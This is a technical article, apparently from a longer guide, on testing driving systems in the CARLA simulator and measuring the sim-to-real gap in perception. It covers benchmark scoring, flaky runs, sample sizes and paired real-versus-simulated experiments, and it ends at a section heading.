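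CARLA may also place fewer pedestrians and vehicles than requested. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, it doesn't record how many it placed. A tester who wants a crowded pavement should count the people on it after the scene loads.

### Deciding what the driving system receives

A driving system in CARLA can work from simulated sensors or receive the true position of every object, which removes perception from the test. If the same planner hits a pedestrian when it uses the detector's output but stops when it has the true positions, the detector is the likely cause.

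The CARLA Leaderboard, the simulator's public ranking, bars entrants from using ground truth. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, a team that does so loses its entry and its access to the platform. Entrants may use up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars, compared with five radars on the nuScenes cars. A separate track also allows a detailed map that includes the lane layout, so a good result there is weaker evidence that the system can detect lane markings.

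The ground truth needs checking when a test includes unusual objects. CARLA assigns each object's class from the folder that holds its model file. Its 28 classes, not counting "unlabeled", group animals, wheelchairs, pushchairs and movable bins together as "dynamic", and people riding in wheelchairs count as "riders". A tester who wants to know how often a detector misses wheelchair users has to label them separately.

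### The same street with one change

Most CARLA benchmarks reuse the scenarios and objects found in training, so a planner may succeed only because it has memorised that kind of scene. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this with 100 pairs of routes, averaging 219 metres, in a large CARLA town with residential, industrial and rural areas. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. The first uses standard CARLA content, and the second contains one change that was absent from training, such as an animal crossing the road where a pedestrian normally would.

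The team tested seven trained models three times each, with different seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices). The models needed no changes because the benchmark runs on an extended version of CARLA 0.9.15. The table gives the driving score and the success rate, which is the share of routes the car finishes in time without an infraction.

| Model | Input | Driving score, familiar | Driving score, changed | Success, familiar | Success, changed |
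|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | one camera | 24.7 | 24.5 | 39.1% | 31.4% |
| UniAD | six cameras | 47.5 | 44.0 | 36.3% | 27.6% |
| Orion | six cameras | 53.0 | 51.2 | 52.0% | 46.0% |
| HiP-AD | six cameras | 74.1 | 67.1 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
| SimLingo | one camera | 82.6 | 71.7 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| TransFuser++ | cameras and lidar | 83.3 | 75.4 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| PlanT 2.0 | ground truth | 87.8 | 73.3 | 85.0% | 58.0% |
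| PDMLite-F2D | ground truth, written rules | 95.6 | 94.0 | 97.0% | 95.3% |

On the changed routes, the success rate of the seven trained models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to their own rate on the familiar routes. The driving score does not fully reflect this drop. For example, TCP's driving score barely changed, while its success rate fell by a fifth. The changed routes can be driven, since PDMLite-F2D, a planner with hand-written rules that the team extended for the new scenarios, solved almost all of them.

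The size of the drop depends on the kind of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues combined driving score and success rate into one figure (their harmonic mean) and averaged the drop over the four strongest models:

| Kind of change | Example | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour needed | Wait at a completely blocked road | 53.6% |
| Unfamiliar object to steer around | Cars parked at odd angles | 33.6% |
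| Unfamiliar reason to brake | An animal instead of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant object | Roadworks in another lane | 4.4% |

The first row reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, because in the pairs with a blocked road, a wall or people walking in the lane, the familiar route is the same road with no event on it. The pairs that swap a pedestrian for an animal isolate unfamiliarity better. Each scenario's result also rests on only about six pairs, because the 100 pairs are divided among 17 scenarios.

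### Which crashes come from perception

Gerstenecker and colleagues designed the benchmark to score driving, so a failed route alone doesn't show what went wrong. They therefore looked at what some of the models detected before failing.

- **Animals.** TransFuser++ and HiP-AD usually reacted to upright animals with long legs, such as deer, but often ignored or misclassified pigs and crocodiles. These are perception failures.
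- **Unfamiliar obstacles.** TransFuser++ reported nothing where a large obstacle was clearly visible in its lidar points, which is a missed detection.
- **Cars parked at odd angles.** TransFuser++ and HiP-AD detected the cars but reported the angle that CARLA normally uses. TransFuser++ sometimes passed them safely anyway.
- **People walking in the lane.** SimLingo often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it hit the pedestrians in 87% of cases.
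- **Blocked road.** In one example, TransFuser++ detected the vehicle across the road and still planned to drive on at full speed, which is a planning failure.
- **Stop signs with snow or stickers.** SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios, but it did recognise the signs. It stopped too far from the line.

PlanT 2.0 gives the strongest evidence that much of the drop has other causes. It receives the true position of every object, so better detection could not have helped it, yet its combined figure fell by 25%, more than that of any model with sensors. When the team removed the cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT's result went from 100 to 0. PlanT is a different planner from the others, though, so subtracting its drop from theirs would not show how much perception causes.

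A tester with access to the models could determine whether a perception error caused each crash by replaying the failed run and adding the true box of the object that the car hit. If the car now avoids the object, the missing or wrong detection caused the crash.

### Calculating the driving score

The driving score for a route is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The final score is the average over all routes. Two versions of the penalty are in use, and the choice between them can change which system ranks first.

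Version 2.0 multiplies one factor for every infraction, as CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets out. Version 2.1, which the Leaderboard adopted in March 2025, adds up a coefficient c for every infraction and divides:

penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of c)

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Factor for one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
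| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Both versions also penalise driving much more slowly than the traffic and taking more than four minutes to complete a scenario, and they deduct any distance driven off the road.

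CARLA Leaderboard versions 2.0 and 2.1 apply nearly the same penalty factor for a single infraction. But after four collisions with vehicles, the factor is 0.13 in version 2.0 and 0.26 in version 2.1.

A car that completes the whole route but hits a pedestrian scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. A car that drives half the route without an infraction and then stops for good scores 50 × 1 = 50. The scores are equal under both versions, although the two runs are very different evidence about safety. A reader therefore also needs the number of collisions of each type per kilometre, which the Leaderboard software reports.

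Recalculating a few scores by hand from that list is worthwhile because the sample result in CARLA's documentation gives a car that ran one red light a penalty factor of 0.8, which matches neither version.

### Stopping early and changing the route length

Under version 2.0, a system could raise its score by stopping early. A system that hits another vehicle once per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6, if it finishes. If it stops after two kilometres, it scores 20 × 0.6², or 7.2. CARLA changed the formula because teams were choosing the best moment to end the run. Under version 2.1, the same system scores 12.5 for finishing and 8.3 for stopping after two kilometres.

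The new rule removes the advantage of stopping early for a system that makes mistakes at a steady rate, but stopping can still give a higher score in other cases. A car that has driven 90% of a route without an infraction has 90 points. If it has more than a 20% chance of hitting a pedestrian at the next crossing, its expected score for driving on is below 90. If it stands still for 180 simulated seconds instead, the route ends and it keeps its 90 points.

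Route length also affects the score. Suppose detector A misses a vehicle every 2 kilometres and causes a collision each time, while detector B falsely detects an obstacle every kilometre, which stops the car for the rest of the route.

| | Routes of 200 m | One route of 10 km, version 2.0 | One route of 10 km, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: collides every 2 km | 96 | 8 | 22 |
| B: gets stuck after 1 km | 90 | 10 | 10 |

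A scores higher on short routes, B does on the long route under the old rule, and A does again under the new one, even though the detectors are the same throughout. CARLA's developers advise against comparing scores from versions 2.0 and 2.1, and scores from benchmarks with different route lengths need the same caution.

### Results on Bench2Drive and the Leaderboard

Long routes explain why published CARLA scores look inconsistent. The Leaderboard's routes are 7 to 10 kilometres long and full of difficult scenarios. MattRoweEAIF (2024) reported in *CARLA CVPR Autonomous Grand Challenge winners announced!* that the team LLM4AD won the challenge's top prize with a score of 6.9 on the sensors track of version 2.0, 23% ahead of the next entry. A car that finished every route but hit five vehicles on each would have scored 7.8.

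Scores on the short routes of Bench2Drive are far higher. TransFuser v6, presented in *LEAD* (2026), uses simulated sensors and reaches a driving score of 95. It also more than doubles the best earlier results on Longest6 v2 and Town13, two benchmarks with longer routes. PDMLite-F2D, which follows written rules and is given the true position of every object, scores 97.0 on Bench2Drive. The two-point gap leaves Bench2Drive little room to distinguish the best systems.

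The ranking also depends on the choice of short routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues list Bench2Drive scores for three sensor-based models: 86.8 for HiP-AD, 85.1 for SimLingo and 84.2 for TransFuser++. On the familiar routes of Fail2Drive the order reverses, with TransFuser++ at 83.3, SimLingo at 82.6 and HiP-AD at 74.1. A lead of two or three points on either benchmark is weak evidence that a model drives better, and even weaker evidence that it detects objects better.

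### Repeated runs with different results

Running the same CARLA test twice can give different results. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency as causes. With concurrency, parts of the program run at the same time and may finish in a different order on each run. A fixed seed repeats the random choices, including which lidar points CARLA drops, but it doesn't control this order.

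*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) measured how much paths differed between repeated runs in a version of CARLA from that time. The difference reached 59 centimetres, and it stayed within 1 centimetre only when the computer used at most 75% of its capacity and the run ended at the first collision. A difference of 59 centimetres can turn a near miss into a collision, so testers should leave spare computing capacity and ignore whatever happens after an impact.

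*Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky, meaning that the result could change between identical runs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found a rate of 1% to 5% in a different simulator, depending on what counted as a failure. The scenarios also differed, so the two rates don't show that one simulator is less reliable than the other.

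The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, which is common but a mistake when the results support a safety claim. The outcome changes most easily where the car only just stops in time, so discarding flaky tests removes many of the closest calls. It is better to keep each one and report how many of its runs failed. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running the same tests in two simulators and giving priority to results on which they agree. This reduces the effect of chance, but two simulators with equally simple radar models can give the same wrong result.

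### How many seeds a test needs

Before comparing two systems, the tester should run one system ten times with the same seed. Any variation in the results comes from the simulator. Ten runs with different seeds then show how much variation the random traffic adds.

The number of runs depends on this spread and on the difference that the tester wants to detect. If s is the standard deviation of the benchmark score between complete repeats and D is the difference between two systems, each system needs about

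runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / D²

If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two systems at 95% confidence requires three runs of each. Detecting a 2-point difference requires 16. The usual three seeds are therefore enough to confirm large improvements but not small ones.

Repeated submissions to a public ranking can also inflate a system's best score. The Leaderboard allows 20 submissions a month. If a system's score varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 identical submissions will on average score 3.7 points above the system's true score.

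A single dangerous scenario may need many runs to reveal a failure. If the detector misses the pedestrian in one run out of five, three runs will all pass about half the time. It takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

Extra seeds don't replace extra streets. TransFuser++ succeeded on 61.1% of the changed routes in Fail2Drive, over 100 routes with three seeds each. If all 300 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be

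0.611 ± 1.96 × √(0.611 × 0.389 / 300)

or 56% to 67%. But runs on the same route tend to have the same outcome. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the correction for grouped data that applies to nuScenes keyframes reduces 300 runs to 150 independent ones, and the interval widens to 53% to 69%. HiP-AD's 56.7% and SimLingo's 55.0% both lie inside it. With ten seeds per route instead of three, the equivalent number rises only from 150 to 182, whereas 300 different routes would count as 300.

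Pairing familiar and changed routes on the same streets gives a narrower interval from the same number of runs. The success rate of TransFuser++ fell by 17 points between the familiar and the changed routes. If the car passed only the familiar route in 22 of the 100 pairs and only the changed route in 5, the interval for the drop would be 7 to 27 points, counting one run per route. If the two sets of routes had been on unrelated streets, it would be about 5 to 30.

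### The case for CARLA as a controlled comparison

Gerstenecker and colleagues argue for CARLA because it allows a controlled comparison, though they don't claim that their results carry over directly to real cars. A tester can keep the place and traffic fixed and check whether a car that yields to a pedestrian would also yield to an animal in the same place. On a real street, the light, the traffic and the driver's speed would change as well.

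They also call robustness in CARLA a "necessary prerequisite" for robustness on the road. This is reasonable for the seven models they tested, which were all trained on CARLA data. If removing a warning sign makes such a model fail, its developers have found a real weakness in how it learned to drive. The argument is weaker for a detector trained only on real images, because the sim-to-real gap may make it miss a rendered pedestrian when it would find a real one.

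A CARLA result can support a claim if the claim is narrow. For example, a tester could write that in CARLA 0.9.15, with three seeds on each of 100 paired routes, one unfamiliar change per route lowered the success rate of TransFuser++ from 78.5% to 61.1%. A claim about perception would also have to include how many of the failed routes the car completes when it is given the true positions of the objects.

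## Measuring the sim-to-real gap in perception

A CARLA benchmark can show that one change to a simulated street makes a driving system fail more often. To apply that result to a real car, a tester needs to know the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a simulated observation, behaviour or test result and its real counterpart. Testers usually measure this gap with a paired test, which runs the same scenario once in simulation and once in reality. They can compare the sensor signals, the detector's output, the driving or the final test result. The two runs may match closely on one of these and poorly on another.

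### Four levels of comparison

| Level | What the tester compares | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Camera images or lidar points | Similarity of pixels, distance between matching points |
| Detector output | Boxes that the same detector reports on both signals | Difference in average precision, share of objects found in both |
| Driving | Path, speed and braking | Distance between the two paths |
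| Verdict | Pass or fail | Share of runs with the same result |

Simulated sensor data can closely match real data and still produce different detections, because the remaining differences may lie in the few pixels that matter for detection. In a 1,600 by 900 pixel image with a 70-degree field of view, a pedestrian 40 metres away fills roughly 800 of 1.4 million pixels. A simulator could render the pedestrian badly and still score well on any measure that averages over the whole image.

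Similar detection scores don't guarantee similar driving either, because average precision and NDS both count missing a car directly ahead the same as missing one parked beside the road.

A simulated car and a real car can drive similarly and still get different test results. Suppose a car at 50 km/h needs 27.7 metres to stop, and the detector finds a pedestrian 0.2 seconds earlier in simulation than in reality. The real car stops 2.8 metres further on. If the pedestrian is 60 metres away when the simulated detector finds her, both cars stop in time. If she is 30 metres away, the simulated car stops in time and the real one hits her at about 9 km/h.

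Agreement on the verdict is also weak evidence of agreement at the earlier levels, because errors can cancel. If a simulated detector finds obstacles too late and the simulated brakes are too strong, the car may stop in the right place, but it would not do so at another speed or on a wet road.

Test engineers judge a simulator by its purpose, and one that is good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing a detector. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. The interviewees considered perception especially hard to test in simulation, because lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are costly to reproduce and perception errors carry over into planning.

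### What 235 studies measured

In a mapping study from October 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 publications that measure the sim-to-real gap in driving tests or try to reduce it. Of these studies, 105 address perception, with 56 on cameras, 23 on lidar, 10 on radar and 16 on a combination of sensors. CARLA is the most common simulator, used in 45 studies. The most common sources of real reference data are KITTI, used in 18 studies, and nuScenes, used in 10.

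The researchers sorted the measures into four families:

| Family of measures | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor signals and perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour and paths | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies use more than one of these families, nine use at least three, and three use all four. Just eight report how often the system passed or failed a test, or how often a human had to take over. Most of the literature therefore can't show whether differences in the images or lidar points change test results.

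Even the 61 studies may not show whether one level affects another, because a study can measure image quality and collisions without checking for a link between them. Lambertenghi and colleagues state that they can't tell from their records how many studies did check. Their metric families also don't match the four levels exactly. The first includes both image similarity and average precision, so a study that compares signals and detections counts as using one family.

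The review of 235 studies concludes that the importance of a gap depends on what the tester uses the simulation for, and that reducing one difference doesn't make the test results credible. Of the studies, 179 try to reduce the gap, but a method that improves on an uncorrected simulator can still leave a gap too large for the test's purpose. The review recommends experiments that trace how a difference in the sensor signal affects the driving and then the test verdict, with the same system and pass mark in simulation and reality.

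The counts describe what researchers publish and don't rank the studies by quality or the methods by success. The team searched one bibliographic database for peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so the mapping leaves out most of what car makers do internally. After a first phase with double checks, the three reviewers split the remaining 2,074 candidates, without routine checks by a second reviewer. The experiments will also be hard to repeat, because 188 of the studies have no published code, data or other material.

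### The Munich experiment

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) traces a failure from the sensors to the test result. The experiment used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor that measures distances up to 5 metres. It also used a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car and its surroundings. The twin's track followed the measured lane markings, and its floor texture came from photographs of the real floor.

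They tested two driving systems:

- **The camera system** is a single neural network that turns images into driving commands. The team trained it on 50 laps of human driving in the main test room.
- **The lidar system** groups the depth sensor's points into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it. Its obstacle detection uses fixed rules and needs no training.

Each system drove in four test modes. They differ in which parts are real:

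| Mode | Car's motion | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated obstacles added |
| Real test | Real | Real |

In the second and third modes, a motion-capture system tracked the real car 100 times a second and moved its twin to the same place, so the simulator could render the view from there. For mixed reality, the software pasted the rendered obstacle into the camera image. In the depth image, it kept the shorter of the real and simulated distances at each pixel.

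The main room had a closed track in a 4 by 4 metre area. In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straight sections. In the hard one, the first obstacle stood on a bend and the second immediately after it. A third scenario used a larger room with a different floor, different lane markings and a background new to the camera system. The table gives the number of failed runs, in which the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

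| System and scenario | Real | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

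Simulation both underestimated and overestimated real performance. In simulation, the camera system failed a scenario that the real car drove without error, but passed in a room where the real car failed every time after about 37% of the track. The lidar system passed all eight simulated runs of the hard scenario, although the real car crashed twice and left the track twice.

### Locating the fault in perception

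The lidar system has separate parts, so the team could replace its perception with the true obstacle positions from the motion-capture system. With these, the car did not fail in any of eight real or eight simulated runs. The Fréchet distance between the real and simulated paths also fell, from 1.37 metres to 0.25. This is the largest gap between the two paths when their points are matched in order as closely as possible. The planner and controls therefore worked, and the fault was in perception. The team attributes the real failures to obstacles that came into view late.

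True positions correct the detector's errors, but they also include obstacles that the sensor can't see yet, so a better detector alone might not have prevented all four failures. The car passed every run with a simulated depth sensor that had the same resolution as the real one, which suggests that the real sensor's errors contributed to the failures, along with the short view.

The camera system has no separate perception part, so the evidence comes from comparing the modes. It failed all five hard runs both in simulation and with the real car in the loop, which rules out the simulated motion as the cause. It failed none in mixed reality, where it received mostly real images. The simulated images therefore caused the failures. Those of scenes with obstacles had a structural similarity of 0.21 to the real images, compared with 0.93 for mixed reality, on a scale where 1 means identical.

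The simulated motion had errors too. Simulated left turns had a radius of about 1 metre instead of 1.8, and the car travelled 30% too far at the same throttle. With the real car in the loop, these errors almost disappeared but the verdicts hardly improved, so perception mattered more than motion in this experiment.

### What mixed reality can and can't test

Mixed reality matched the number of real failures in all six rows of the table. For the lidar system's hard scenario, it also matched the types, with two collisions and two lane departures. The collisions happened at the same obstacle as in the real runs, but the lane departures were at slightly different places. The paths differed by 0.84 metres. Testing with the real car in the loop produced two failures, but one was at a different obstacle and the other was on a different part of the track.

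Part of the match arises because most of a mixed-reality image is a real photograph, which makes a high similarity score almost inevitable. The obstacle is still rendered, and its position in the image is less accurate at greater distances. With two obstacles side by side, the overlap between the real and pasted boxes fell from 75% at 40 centimetres to 29% at 160 centimetres. Mixed reality is therefore good evidence of how a system copes with real backgrounds, light and sensor noise, but weaker evidence of whether it recognises a real pedestrian, because the pedestrian is simulated.

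*Sim-on-Wheels* (2023) applies the same idea to a full-size car, which drives on a real road while its software receives camera images with virtual obstacles added. The study measured the gap at three of the four levels by comparing images with real and virtual obstacles pixel by pixel, the perception software's output on both, and the braking commands when the car approached a real object and its virtual copy from the same starting point. All three differences were small, though the car's path still differed slightly. A tester could use this method to test how a car responds to a child running into the road without putting a child at risk.

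### Limits of scale and number

The Munich car is a toy-sized vehicle without realistic suspension or weight, and it drove on two indoor tracks with a few static obstacles. The simulator's images were also far from photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap for the camera system. Lambertenghi and colleagues expect similar problems, but of a different magnitude, with full-size cars and industrial simulators. Both driving systems ran on a desktop workstation, so the test left out the car's own computer. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees reports that a model can behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle.

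The numbers of runs are also small. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 16% to 84% for four failures in eight runs, and 0% to 37% for no failures in eight. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, a split at least as uneven as 4 and 0 would occur about 8% of the time. The conclusion has more support than this comparison alone, because the failures recurred in mixed reality and disappeared when the true obstacle positions were used.

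The stopping rule affects the figures slightly. The team repeated each real test in the main room at least five times, and continued until at least four runs had succeeded. The eighth and last run of the hard scenario therefore had to be a success. Without it, the car failed in four of seven runs, or 57%.

### Which lidar effects matter

In *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023), Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi measured the gap with full-size sensors. They recorded twenty 20-second scenes on a Californian highway with a vehicle carrying three lidars. They rebuilt each scene in simulation with the same vehicles in the same places, simulated the lidar points, and ran the same detector, motion predictor and planner on the real and the simulated points.

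They then added one real effect at a time. For example, they deleted every simulated point for which the real lidar had received no echo. They needed the real recording to do this, so the experiment shows how much a perfect model of an effect would help.

The table gives three measures. The first is the difference between the detector's average precision on real and on simulated points. The second is the average precision of the detections on simulated points, with the detections on real points used as ground truth, so it would be 100 if the detector reported the same objects in both. The third is the distance between the two planned positions five seconds ahead.

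| Simulated lidar | Difference in average precision | Agreement of detections | Difference between plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic simulator | 4.7 | 77 | 3.2 m |
| Missing echoes removed | 3.5 | 75 | 3.3 m |
| Distances corrected | 5.2 | 88 | 1.8 m |
| Missing echoes removed and distances corrected | 0.9 | 93 | 0.9 m |
| Basic simulator without other vehicles' motion | 20 | 49 | 4.6 m |

A lidar gets no echo when a pulse hits a dark surface or glances off a shiny one. Removing these dropped points from the simulated cloud made it more like the real one, but detections on the two clouds agreed slightly less. Removing them improved agreement only when the team also corrected the distances of the remaining points, which fixes errors in vehicle shapes and in how the simulator treats materials such as window glass.

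A car at 30 m/s moves 3 metres in the tenth of a second a lidar takes to complete one turn, so it can look stretched or compressed in the point cloud. Leaving out this distortion did more damage than anything else in the study. The recording vehicle's own movement mattered little, probably because the software had already corrected for it. CARLA's lidar does not simulate motion distortion by default.

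One lidar pulse can return several echoes, for instance from a window and from the seat behind it. These extra echoes made up only about 5% of the points, but adding them improved sim-to-real agreement in detections and plans.

Vehicle shapes rebuilt from real lidar points gave an agreement of 77, compared with 68 for shapes modeled by artists. CARLA's vehicles are also modeled by artists.

The first column of the table does not predict the others well. Correcting the distances slightly increased the difference in average precision but made the plans much more alike. Manivasagam and colleagues explain that totals can be equal even when the mistakes differ, as can also happen with rendered camera images.

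The study ran only open-loop tests on one highway with one company's software, so it didn't measure whether small differences between plans grow once the car acts on them.

### Identical scenes on a race track

Training a detector in simulation and testing it on real data gives another measure of the gap, but the result often has several causes. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which the best mAP was 87% for detectors trained and tested on CARLA data, but 19% for detectors trained on CARLA and tested on KITTI. Such a drop could come from the simulated lidar or from differences between CARLA's streets and the German streets in KITTI.

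Huch and colleagues took recordings of full-size autonomous race cars in Las Vegas and replayed all the cars' satellite-navigation positions in a simulator. This gave them 6,000 pairs of real and simulated point clouds of the same moments. They trained two types of detector separately on the real and the simulated clouds. When tested on real data, the detectors trained on simulated clouds had an average precision around 14% lower than those trained on real ones.

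The remaining gap must come mostly from the simulated sensor and the shapes, since the cars were in the same places. The real recordings contain points up to 12 metres below the sensor, probably false echoes, while the simulated ones reach only 1.5 metres below it. The simulated clouds also have about 8% more points. Adding simple random noise to the simulated distances narrowed the gap, but removing points to imitate physical losses made no difference.

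The race track makes the comparison clean, but every target is the same model of car, so the result provides no evidence about pedestrians or about telling a van from a bus.

### Intensity and other details

Intensity, the strength of each echo, helps a detector recognise reflective signs or number plates. Huch and colleagues left it out because they hadn't validated the simulated values, so their 14% doesn't include error from intensity. CARLA calculates intensity from distance alone. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2025) describes a more detailed approach in HELIOS++, a laser-surveying simulator that calculates the reflected energy from each material's properties. *Learning to Simulate Realistic LiDARs* (2022) presents a neural network, trained on real recordings, that predicts both intensity and missing points from the colours in a camera image.

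A tester can measure how much a detector depends on lidar intensity using only real recordings. If the detector's score barely changes when every intensity is set to the same value, errors in simulated intensity can't affect its results much. If the score drops sharply, a CARLA test of that detector is unreliable unless the tester retrains it without intensity.

Some of the gap has nothing to do with physics. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026), a paper from November, examines detectors for lidars mounted beside two real intersections, in Hannover and Los Angeles. Developers could train them only on digital twins of the sites. Four differences determined the scores:

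- The twins contained no walking pedestrians.
- Their frames had about 220,000 points, while the test frames had 50,000.
- Their objects were smaller, with fewer points and tighter boxes than the real annotations.
- One twin was out of position relative to the real sensor.

A detector trained on data without pedestrians will miss them, however realistic the lidar model is. Testers should therefore compare the classes, box sizes, point counts and sensor positions in the two datasets before attributing the sim-to-real gap to the simulated sensor.

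The gap also depends on the detector's design. *Analysis of Point Cloud Domain Gap Effects for 3D Object Detection Evaluation* found this with detectors trained on real data and scored on CARLA data, the direction that matters most for testing. One detector could therefore beat another in CARLA only because simulated points reduce its accuracy less. *OLISTER*, a thesis that compares nuScenes with a CARLA-based dataset called carlaScenes, found that the change from synthetic to real data mattered far more than a change in lidar resolution, so giving the simulated lidar the right number of beams closes only a small part of the gap.

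### Making simulated images look real

Researchers often try to reduce the gap for cameras by altering simulated images after rendering. The mapping study includes 41 studies that generate or alter sensor data or scenes. Of these, 14 use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, and 12 use networks that learn to produce images a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

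*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) rebuilt recorded drives in a digital twin of the same district, pairing each real photograph with a simulator image from the same position. A diffusion model trained on these pairs then turned simulator images of new scenes into photorealistic ones. The camera detector DETR3D, trained on the generated images, reached 93% of the mAP of a version trained on real images from the district. Adding real data from other places to the generated images raised its mAP above that of the version trained only on real local images.

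The method could save a company much of the cost of labelling data from a new city, but the result is indirect evidence for testing. The 93% comes from training a detector on generated images and testing it on real ones, whereas a tester needs to know whether a detector trained on real images detects the same objects in a generated image as in a photograph of the same scene.

There is even less evidence about pass/fail verdicts. The Munich experiment gives an upper limit on what better images could achieve. When real images replaced most of the simulated ones, the camera system went from failing every hard run to passing every one, and from passing every run in the new room to failing every one. A perfect image translator should have the same effect, because the camera system's verdicts depended on the images. But Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that current translators can add objects that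 weren't there, take extra computing time and don't correct errors in the car's motion. In their set-up, a new image arrived every 50 milliseconds, so a translator that took longer than that would have delayed the car's reactions and could have caused failures.

To find out whether a translator improves a test, the tester can run each scenario in plain simulation, in translated simulation and as a real drive. The translator helps if the translated results match the real ones more often than the plain simulation results do. The tester should also compare the translated images with the simulator's ground truth, because a translator, like a generative world model, can change or remove an object.

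### Rates of false confidence and false alarm

Simulated and real-world tests can reach different verdicts in two ways. False confidence means the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, which can put a dangerous car on the road. A false alarm is the reverse, and it wastes engineers' time on a fault that doesn't exist.

The Munich results provide an example. The real and simulated tests cover 29 runs each, and the runs weren't matched one by one. But in every row of the table above, the simulated runs either all passed or all failed, so any way of pairing them gives the same counts:

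| | Passed in reality | Failed in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 17 | 7 | 24 |
| Failed in simulation | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 7 | 29 |

The rates follow from the rows:

false confidence = 7 / 24 = 29%

false alarm = 5 / 5 = 100%

Simulation and reality agreed in 17 of 29 runs (59%), and every agreement was a pass. The simulator exposed none of the seven real failures (the "failed in reality" column). This 0 of 7 measures the simulator's ability to find real failures, whereas the 29% rate of false confidence is the risk that a simulated pass is wrong.

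The rate of false confidence depends on the choice of scenarios. Without the easy scenario, which every system passed in every mode, the rate would be 7 of 14, or 50%. With 100 more easy runs, it would be 7 of 124, or 6%, although the simulator would be no better. With or without these changes, the simulator found none of the real failures, so a reader should ask for the whole table and for separate figures on easy and borderline scenarios. The seven failures come from only two combinations of system and scenario, which is too few to predict the rates elsewhere.

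The counts can't be worked out exactly for mixed reality. In the lidar system's hard scenario, four of eight runs failed in mixed reality and four of eight failed in reality, but no mixed-reality run corresponds to a particular real run. If the failures occurred at random, about half of the pairs would disagree, as would about half of the pairs between two sets of real runs. When a real car fails only some of the time, the tester should compare failure rates over many runs and repeat the real test to see how much its results vary.

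A tester can lower the rate of false confidence by making the simulated test stricter. Suppose 100 paired braking tests give these results with two different pass marks in simulation, while the real test only requires the car not to hit anything:

| Pass mark in simulation | Simulated passes | Of these, failed in reality | Simulated failures | Of these, passed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 5 (25%) |
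| Stops at least 1 metre short | 65 | 2 (3%) | 35 | 14 (40%) |

The stricter threshold removes most of the false confidence but adds nine false alarms. In their mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues accept this trade-off where missed failures have serious consequences, as long as the tester reports both rates. The tester should choose the margin on one set of paired tests and measure the rates on another, because a margin fitted to known results will look more reliable than it is.

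## Combining simulated and real results into one case

Paired tests show where a simulator is misleading. If they also show that simulated and real results rise and fall together, a tester can use thousands of cheap simulated runs to make an estimate from a few expensive real ones more precise. The gain can be large for an average, such as the average distance to the nearest car, but it is small for rare perception failures. The authorities that approve vehicles also want more than a statistical estimate.

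### Correcting a real average with simulated runs

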